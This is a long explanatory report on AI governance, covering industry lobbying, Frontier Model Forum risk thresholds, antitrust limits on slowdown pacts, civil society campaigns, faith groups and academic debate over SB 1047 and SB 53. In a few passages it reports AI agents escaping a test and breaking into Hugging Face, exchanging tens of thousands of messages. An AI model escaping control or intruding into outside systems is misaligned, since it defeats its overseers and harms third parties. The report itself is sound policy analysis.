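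David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, made a similar argument in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. He said models would have to queue for approval while China imposed no such limits. Sacks was not speaking for an association, but his warning about delay applies more directly to frontier AI than DigitalEurope's estimate does.

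### How much the industry spends

No reliable total exists for spending on AI lobbying. American lobbyists must report their spending and the subjects they worked on, but they don't have to divide the money by subject. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, therefore counts organisations that mention AI in their reports, giving a bank that mentions it once the same weight as OpenAI. It found 648 such organisations in 2024, up from 458 in 2023.

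Individual companies' lobbying totals are more informative when AI is most of their business. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also reported about $3 million in 2025, roughly equal to the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for its 2025 financial year. Meta reported about $26 million, but its lobbyists also worked on privacy, child safety and competition law. These figures leave out state lobbying, advertising and most payments to think tanks.

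In October 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that 733 organisations in the digital industry were spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. They added up what companies and associations had declared in the EU's lobbying register, which relies on the organisations' own estimates. The total covers lobbying on all subjects and can't be compared directly with the American figures. Both sets of figures show the industry's lobbying growing quickly, but neither measures how much of it worked.

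### Why companies ask for rules

The economist Bruce Yandle offered one explanation in a 1983 article about laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups didn't need to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had money to reward them for it. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea to AI in June 2023. He cast believers in AI risk as the Baptists, and chief executives who wanted protection from startups and open-source competitors as the bootleggers.

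George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is one form of regulatory capture. An industry can also benefit from having no rules, or rules that nobody enforces. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen described companies influencing the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. The interviews show what experts worry about, but they don't measure how often capture happens.

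In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful AI models. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued against a new agency. Microsoft also called for licensing that month, and both IBM and Microsoft belong to BSA, a software trade association. An association with members on both sides will find it hard to support licensing, even if some of them sincerely want it. Its silence or opposition may just reflect how it reaches agreement.

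In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, while TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. SB 53 fits the bootlegger account poorly because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it did little to keep out startups. Anthropic may still have gained a little, since it already published a safety framework and a rival without one would have had more work to comply. The associations' opposition better fits the experts' fear of weak regulation.

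In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compared this to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. It expressed particular concern about open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's paid products and which the government could block if they failed a test.

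Anthropic could profit from such a rule. But the core safety argument also supports it, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Yandle's account explains why a rule might pass, but doesn't show whether the rule is good. A better test of motive is whether a company supports rules that cost it money. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, without waiting for its competitors to agree. Support for a slowdown is a less clear test. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Slowing every company at once would delay Anthropic's own progress, but might also protect its lead.

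Associations make capture hard to prove because they don't usually publish how their members voted. If an association defeats a rule that a member company endorsed in public, outsiders usually can't tell whether the company let that happen or argued for the rule inside the association and lost.

### Pressure from other industries

Companies outside the AI industry sometimes want stricter treatment of it because they would pay for its mistakes. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers including AIG and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related losses from some business policies. They weren't asking for AI safety laws, but a company that can't insure its use of AI has a strong reason to be careful. Yoshua Bengio's licensing proposal would give insurers even more power by requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so a developer could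 not get a licence for a model that no insurer would cover.

Record labels and film studios have directly backed the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would let people control digital copies of their voice and likeness. Legislators reintroduced it in April 2025, when OpenAI and YouTube also supported it. Like the unions' demands, the bill deals with harm to a particular trade and would not limit what a frontier model can do.

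### How the Frontier Model Forum sets risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a model's developer will act. Each forum member sets its own thresholds and publishes them in a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the company will test for severe risks and when it will add safeguards or stop. Forum staff compare these thresholds, discuss them with outside experts and publish what the thresholds have in common.

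The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) shows that all six members had some version of the same threshold for biology. A model crosses it if, compared with other available resources, it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The model then needs further assessment or stronger safeguards, but the developer doesn't automatically have to stop.

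The companies share the same wording but use different baselines. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with the research and tools publicly available at the time of the test. Amazon's test becomes easier to pass as public tools improve, because a new model then adds less. The forum also acknowledges that nobody has defined "significantly", so two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions.

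The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a two-step decision. A developer first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then asks whether the protected model is safe enough to release or train further. To answer the second question, a company can hold risk to a fixed standard or consider only the risk its model adds to what already exists. A fixed standard may leave the company behind less careful competitors, but considering only added risk can contribute to "risk creep". If ten models in a row each raise the risk by 5%, each increase may look acceptable, but the total risk grows by 63%.

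Loss of control is the least developed part of this work. The forum lists biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour as the main areas of concern, and says every member's framework covers at least two of them. A member could therefore leave out autonomous behaviour, the area closest to the core safety argument. The forum says there are no established methods for assessing this area.

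The companies' frameworks did not prevent the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. OpenAI was a founding member of the forum and had published a framework in 2023. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI voluntarily paused part of its training and its work on its next-generation model, but only after the escape.

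Critics of self-regulation object mainly to companies making the decisions. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, given the incentives of companies racing for customers and investors. Members of the Frontier Model Forum choose the thresholds, run or commission most of the tests, and decide what happens next. The forum's *Membership* requires a member's safety process to be capable of delaying a release, but the forum has no legal power to delay one itself. Its defenders can reply that governments had few thresholds of their own to adopt, and that outsiders can hold a company to a published promise.

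The White House has also chosen a voluntary approach. In late September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about risks. These commitments resemble those Western companies made at the Seoul AI summit earlier that year. But the alliance works under a research institute that belongs to a government ministry, so it probably tells companies what the government wants at least as much as it lobbies on their behalf.

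### Could companies legally agree to slow down?

Companies that want to do more than compare thresholds risk breaking the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to develop models more slowly could count as an agreement to limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover such a promise.

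Antitrust worries had already discouraged milder forms of cooperation. Employees of leading developers often say privately that their companies' lawyers are a central reason the companies don't collaborate more, according to Just Security. In late 2024 the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration, which left the lawyers with less guidance. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about rivals who copy a model by collecting its answers. They were unsure how much they could legally share, according to a Bloomberg report that the International Center for Law & Economics cited.

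In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he proposed was legally difficult and would need government support. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting on safety (AP, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'*, 2026).

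Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claimed the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and asked to represent other subscribers across the country. As evidence, they cited the public support that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis gave Amodei's essay the day it was published (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cited *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by AI company employees.

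The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. To win, the subscribers must show that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself to support such a claim. Executives who praise the same essay may have agreed only with its argument, but the essay openly invited them to coordinate.

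By early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called the request "moat-digging" and suspected that the companies wanted both regulation and an exemption to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who ran antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice under President Biden, said that genuine safety work needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who now runs antitrust enforcement at the department, offered to meet any frontier company with a specific concern.

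Woodward also pointed to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement is a good template for warning a competitor about a newly discovered way around an AI model's safeguards, but it offers much less guidance on whether competitors may agree on a release date.

In November 2026 the US Chamber asked its panel of antitrust experts, many of them former senior enforcers, whether the law should give special protection to AI companies that agree to slow down. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One wanted the government to regulate frontier AI in advance instead, arguing that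 the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to prevent the risks themselves. The answers were anonymous and came from a panel the Chamber had chosen, so they reflect informed opinion rather than a poll of the profession.

Another expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case that is especially unfavourable to AI companies. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that defended a slowdown by saying that racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

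Frontier developers have a safer legal route through legislation. The Supreme Court ruled in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that competitors may lobby together for a law even if it would restrict competition. The subscribers suing the AI companies accept this and don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Frontier developers could therefore ask jointly for a law that slows all of them, and trade associations are the obvious bodies to organise this. But the developers would have to win over the other members of associations such as TechNet, which opposed even SB 53.

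## How do rights, consumer, child-safety and faith groups take part?

Rights, consumer, child-safety and faith groups have far less money for lobbying than AI companies do and can't call a strike, so they depend on lawsuits, publicity and moral authority. Most came to AI through a harm they already worked on, such as police surveillance, unsafe products or online abuse.

### What each group fears and how it works

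Rights groups such as Amnesty International and the American Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) mainly worry about governments and companies that use AI to watch people, sort them and deny them things. They speak for benefit claimants, migrants and others who seldom get a hearing, though those people did not choose them. They write many joint letters and sometimes sue. In 2020 several Dutch groups persuaded a court in The Hague to stop SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to flag people who might commit welfare fraud. Suing over a catastrophe that hasn't happened is much harder, because courts usually require harm that has already occurred or soon will.

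Consumer groups treat AI as a product that may be unsafe or dishonestly sold. They speak for buyers and are good at testing products. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that a talking teddy bear built on an OpenAI model would discuss sex and explain how to light matches. OpenAI ended the toy maker's access to its models, and the company briefly stopped selling the bear.

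Child-safety groups worry about children becoming attached to chatbots, chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves, and people using AI to make sexual images of children. Some groups monitor companies. Common Sense Media, an American charity, for example, publishes risk ratings of AI products for parents. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in 2023.

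Their most effective advocates have been bereaved parents. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In September 2025 she testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Matthew Raine, who was suing OpenAI over the death of his 16-year-old son. Six weeks later Character.AI announced it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. Regulators were also investigating by then, so the hearing alone doesn't explain the decision.

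These cases are somewhat relevant to the core safety argument. No company wants its chatbot to encourage a child's suicide, so if the parents' claims are right, developers could not reliably control what their models had learned to do. But age checks and parental controls would do nothing about a model that escapes from a laboratory. Child safety is also a popular cause that companies can associate themselves with, and OpenAI has funded one child-safety coalition.

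Faith groups worry about human dignity, work and war, and some also worry about people treating machines as gods. They speak for their believers and teach them what to think about AI. The Vatican also collects signatures for a pledge called the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft and IBM signed it in 2020, and leaders of several other religions signed later. It commits them to principles such as transparency and impartiality, but nobody enforces it.

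### Who got into the summits

About 100 people attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). Connected by Data, which campaigns to give the public a say over data, organised the letter with Britain's Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. UNI Global Union, an international union federation that also signed, quoted the letter's complaint that the closed-door summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI.

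Damini Satija of Amnesty International pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) that Sunak had promoted AI tools to fight benefit fraud only a week earlier. She asked where the government was regulating to protect the most marginalised communities.

A few civil society delegates did get in. On the summit's first day, twelve organisations and individual researchers issued a joint statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then pass new ones that would:

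- require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's development and deployment;
- give people redress, and make someone legally liable, when things go wrong;
- let regulators impose sanctions.

The delegates also set three priorities for any new AI institute. It should study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory. It should be independent of industry, since companies should not "assign and mark their own homework". And it should not let a need for more research delay protections that the evidence already justified, such as mandatory transparency.

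At the end, they wrote that governments had admitted so few of them that they could offer only the views of "a limited few", and they asked for more people from outside the Global North. They also objected to treating a narrow part of the AI industry as the main experts, because they thought this would give technology companies even more power.

The signatories asked for rules on "the full range of risks", including frontier risk, and said that acting on current harms would lay the groundwork for dealing with later ones. One of the twelve signatories was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks.

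*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 recorded 600,000 participants and was the first in the series that wasn't invitation-only. But the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the leading chief executives attended. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who had signed the Bletchley statement, raised the exclusion on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room for the last session of the last day. The summit's dates also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

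Civil society groups also had limited access to earlier summits. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group and another Bletchley signatory, wrote that the summits' second day had consistently been for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society participants. At the 2025 Paris summit, civil society groups could join working groups, but their influence varied and they had limited access to the main event, according to *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* by CCG, a research centre in Delhi. Even India's own groups had little presence at the Delhi summit, which Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit promises little more than spectacle* connected to shrinking freedom for human rights organisations in the country. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026)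 called engagement with civil society "woefully absent from the start".

Non-governmental organisations could attend the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, if they obtained accreditation. The meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 outside organisations, among them companies and universities, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

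In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions praised the dialogue as an important start, but reported few chances to speak directly with governments and too few women and Indigenous people. They asked for help with visas, and for confirmation when organisers put them on the speakers' list. These requests suggest that civil society groups could attend but didn't yet have much say. Even full participation would have given them limited power, because the governments there weren't negotiating binding rules.

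### The European campaign on the AI Act

Rights groups had much more influence on a law in the European Union. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That November, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of rights groups, joined more than 100 other organisations in publishing demands that the Act ban the uses of AI they considered most dangerous and give rights to people on whom AI is used.

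| What the coalition wanted | What the final Act does | What the coalition lost |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on facial recognition and similar identification in public places | Bans live use by police, with exceptions for serious crimes, missing people and imminent threats | Police may still search recorded footage, under conditions |
| A ban on emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Police and border agencies may use it |
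| A ban on predictive policing | Bans predicting that someone will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits | Predictions about places remain legal |
| A ban on social scoring by companies as well as governments | Bans certain harmful scoring by both | Little |
| A ban on harmful uses against migrants, such as risk profiling | Treats several of these uses as high-risk | There is no general ban |
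| Assessments of how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights | Requires them from public bodies, providers of public services, and some banks and insurers | Most private employers are exempt |
| A public register of high-risk systems | Creates one | Entries on policing and migration are not public |
| Rights for affected people | Lets them complain to a regulator and ask for explanations of some decisions | Regulators don't have to provide a remedy |

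The European Parliament adopted much of the coalition's list in June 2023, including a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. Governments, which run the police and border forces, won most of the exceptions in the final negotiations that December and kept national security outside the Act. The coalition had more success with elected members who could take up its language than against interior ministries.

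The coalition can't take all the credit for its gains. The Commission's first draft already restricted live facial recognition and banned social scoring by public authorities. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for several of the wider bans in June 2021, five months before the coalition published its list. The impact assessments are stronger evidence of the coalition's influence, since the Commission's draft didn't require them and the coalition had made them a central demand. Consumer organisations gained the ability to bring collective claims when companies break the Act.

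These provisions govern where and how an organisation may use AI, so a police force could break several of them with fairly simple software. They do not limit what a frontier model can do, and a developer could train a very dangerous one without breaking any of them. The Act covers the most capable general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

### Should present harms or catastrophic risk come first?

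The argument at Bletchley had started in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on imagined future minds and left out harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated media so that people can recognise it.

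People who put present harms first have a strong case on evidence. The Bletchley delegates cited a decade of research on discrimination, security failures and lost privacy, while nobody has a record of superintelligence to study. Their argument about institutions is even stronger, because a regulator that has never forced a welfare agency to open a biased system to inspection is unlikely to stop OpenAI from training a model. Enforcing today's law would give the regulator staff, legal precedents and some practice in confronting large companies. Survey experiments have found little evidence for another claim some of them make, that talk of extinction distracts the public.

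The best argument on the other side is that people can recover from most present harms but perhaps not from losing control of advanced AI. A court can order a government to pay a wrongly refused benefit. The order may come too late to save the claimant's home, which is why rights groups also want protection in advance, but there is still a functioning court. If people lost control of advanced AI, there might be no institution left to put things right, so governments would have to act on weaker evidence than they normally require. Rules about how organisations use AI may also apply too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, before any employer or police force had used them.

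That breach caused no catastrophe, but it makes the 2023 letter's word "remote" seem harder to defend. It doesn't show that present harms matter less. Independent testing, legal liability and regulators who can impose penalties would help with both present harms and the risks the letter called remote, so the two camps could support much of the same law. They would disagree about its details, because an audit for racial bias won't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and pausing frontier training does very little for a migrant whom a border agency's existing software has wrongly flagged.

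### Red lines

Rights groups and AI specialists cooperated on weapons before they argued about chatbots. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to seek a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny assassin drones, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell showed it at a campaign event at the UN in Geneva. The rights groups worried about civilians and legal responsibility, while the specialists also worried about cheap weapons of mass killing, but the same ban would have satisfied both groups.

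In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, Gebru and other critics of extinction talk urged EU legislators to cover general-purpose AI in the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute had also been lobbying for this.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines applied the idea to AI as a whole. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no one may cross. *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview published by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, gives examples of two kinds of limit. Some would ban certain uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, social scoring or putting it in command of nuclear weapons. Others would apply to the systems themselves. Developers could not release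 AI that improves itself without human authorisation or helps to build weapons of mass destruction, and people would have to be able to switch off any system at once if they lost control of it.

Rights groups had already campaigned against most of the uses on the first list. The second list comes almost directly from the core safety argument. Supporters could sign because of either one, since the organisers offered both only as examples and left the final list to scientists and diplomats. This helped the organisers gather signatures but postponed the hardest choice, which is what a government should give up first when others will not accept the full list.

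The campaigners hoped that states would endorse the first proposals in India, discuss them at the UN dialogue in Geneva and start negotiating a treaty by the end of the year. In July the five civil society coalitions were still asking the dialogue's co-chairs to call for prohibitions, so the plan was well behind schedule. CADE's list of recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary includes human rights, children's protection and international cooperation, but not red lines.

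The coalitions' list still shows how far some rights advocates had moved since Bletchley. According to the Global Network Initiative, the coalitions wanted bans or moratoriums on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, and AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They asked for a precautionary approach and said accountability after harm was not enough. They didn't ask for limits on superintelligence or on AI systems that build better AI systems.

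### Do faith groups address loss of control?

In *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), a note approved by Pope Francis, two Vatican offices wrote that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity, and that this danger "demands serious attention". They raised it while discussing war, reasoning that it is a small step from machines that kill on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. But they considered deliberate misuse by people more pressing, and described AI as a tool that extends human power. The core safety argument is about systems that people can no longer use as tools, so the note accepts that catastrophe is possible but mostly leaves out how loss of control would cause it.

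Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching released on May 25, 2026. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) describes a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city together. Leo asks for international rules to curb the technological arms race, and accepts that people may sometimes need to adopt AI more slowly. He devotes long passages to work, truth, war and the power of a few companies. He doesn't mention superintelligence or engineered pandemics, and writes almost entirely about what people do to one another using AI.

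At the launch of his encyclical, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. In the encyclical, he mainly uses this to mean freeing AI from military and commercial rivalry, rather than banning dangerous models. He therefore accepts a good part of the case for binding limits, including its premise about competition, without endorsing the forecast that AI could escape human control.

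The encyclical disappointed writers worried about catastrophic risk. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) compared parts of it to an AI ethics paper from 2022. The article noted that the Vatican had discussed catastrophic risk the year before, and that Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, had written that superintelligence must not proceed without sufficient oversight. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Olle Häggström disagreed with the Pope's views on work but said he would readily forgive them for the sake of an alliance against big technology companies. He thought the encyclical's silence on extinction was a worse flaw. But popes write encyclicals to guide Catholics for generations, which is a good reason to avoid forecasts about particular machines.

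Some American evangelicals have addressed loss of control more directly. A 2019 statement of principles on AI by Southern Baptist leaders dealt mostly with human dignity, work, sexuality, privacy and war. But in May 2025 two prominent evangelicals, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump supporting AI that cures diseases and opposing autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. They told him they did not want to slow progress, and their letter did not ask for a pause.

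Interest among faith groups grew after the Hugging Face breach. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, published by a British church newspaper in September 2026, described Christians as only beginning to weigh in on whether AI could end humanity. The next day Russell Moore, a Christianity Today columnist who once ran the Southern Baptists' public policy arm, asked why no one cared that leading AI executives agreed their systems were almost beyond human control (*AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, 2026). The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on AI in August, and the National Association of Evangelicals has issued a policy statement on AI, according to Mint's *AI has a god problem*. Some faith groups have also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

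Some churchgoers come to the subject through scripture rather than policy. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God" and connected it with the Book of Revelation. He told Mint that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had not heard so much anxiety about anything else, including war and the economy. Listeners who believe scripture foretold an AI disaster may see little point in a licensing law. But Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, says churches are very good at helping worried people speak up for their communities, particularly in places like the Midwest.

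## What do academics and professional societies add?

Few legislators can judge whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen, so they ask academics. Academics summarise research for governments, advise officials and testify. At the May 2023 Senate hearing where OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for licensing, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called for safety reviews like those for new drugs. Campaigns also collect academics' signatures to show that a proposal has expert support. In Fathom's *Open Letter*, scholars backing a California AI bill, SB 813, cited their "decades of collective research".

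Academics come to the subject from different fields. AI safety researchers such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, study how AI systems could escape human control, and most of them accept much of the core safety argument. Economists, lawyers and social scientists usually start with other questions, such as who pays for an accident or who loses work, and their arguments often depend less on forecasts about superintelligence. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, predicted in 2024 that AI would add little to economic growth over the next decade, but has still argued for regulating it.

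### Academics on both sides of SB 1047

SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risk, publicly divided academics. On August 6, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune (2024) that it would harm universities, the public sector and small companies, which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. She expected its penalties and shutdown rules to discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download. Universities use these models for teaching and research. Researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California also opposed the bill, calling its benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical", according to CalChamber (2024), a business lobby that also opposed it.

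The next day Russell and three other professors, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Lawrence Lessig, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They noted that the bill didn't require a licence. TIME reported that the bill's sponsor had already exempted original developers from the shutdown rules once a model left their control, which answered part of Li's objection. Bengio (2024) replied to Li in Fortune the following week. But Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with her.

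Eighty-one academics, including several law professors and two philosophers, signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. They disagreed about the risks but all wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. One of their main arguments was that a developer would have to pay only if its model caused or materially enabled a disaster and the developer had failed to take reasonable care. They reasoned that if this prospect stopped a company from releasing a model, the company itself must think the model too dangerous.

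This argument for liability applies to any dangerous product and doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence. But a company might also hold back a fairly safe model because it feared an unpredictable jury. Liability might also not deter a company enough if a catastrophe would cost far more than the company could pay.

The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone could test models well enough. Opponents called risk forecasting and capability tests unscientific. Supporters replied that companies had already promised to run such tests and should be required to do so. Both sides could be right, since a test can be worth running but too crude to justify a large fine.

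Some of these academics had other interests in the outcome. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark signed the supporters' letter as physicists, but they also help run the Future of Life Institute. Li's startup had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill. Their arguments may still be sound, but legislators could not treat any of the three as a neutral academic.

### The California working group

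Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he thought it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked Li to lead a report on how the state should approach frontier AI. She led it with Jennifer Tour Chayes, Berkeley's dean of computing, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

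*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared as a draft in March 2025 and in final form in June. Five of the draft's 24 reviewers, including Bengio and Lessig, had signed the academics' letter supporting SB 1047. More than 60 people and organisations sent comments, and academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them.

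The working group said companies should publish how they manage severe risks and outsiders should be able to check, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify." It also recommended protecting whistleblowers, legally protecting independent researchers who test models, and creating an incident reporting system. It took no position on any bill and left out AI's effects on jobs, which unions care about most.

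Most importantly, the group defined evidence broadly, to include predictions, simulations and historical comparisons. Opponents of SB 1047 had dismissed the bill's benefits as hypothetical. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. They also described how tobacco and oil companies had hidden or played down their own research on the dangers of their products. A group co-led by SB 1047's best-known academic critic had therefore accepted that governments could act before a catastrophe, though it didn't recommend a pause or any limit on what companies could build.

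Consultation changed some details of the report. The final version has more evidence that models could help novices make biological weapons, stronger criticism of rules based only on computing power, and a discussion of protecting whistleblowers who are not employees.

### What SB 53 took from the report

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office called the law responsive to the report's recommendations, and the report's three co-leaders said it moved the state towards their principles. All of them had reasons to present the law as a success, so its text is better evidence of how closely it follows the report.

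| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should publish how they manage severe risks | Requires this of large developers | The law sets no safety standard of its own |
| Independent experts should evaluate models | Makes large developers describe their use of outside assessors | Legislators dropped mandatory audits |
| Researchers who test models should have legal protection | Nothing | All of it |
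| Whistleblowers should have protection, possibly including contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks | Legislators removed contractors |
| Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to | Does both | Little |
| Rules should not depend on computing power alone or on general measures of company size | Combines computing power with revenue | No test of what a model can do |
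| Officials should be able to update these thresholds | Has a state department recommend changes every year | Only legislators can make the changes |

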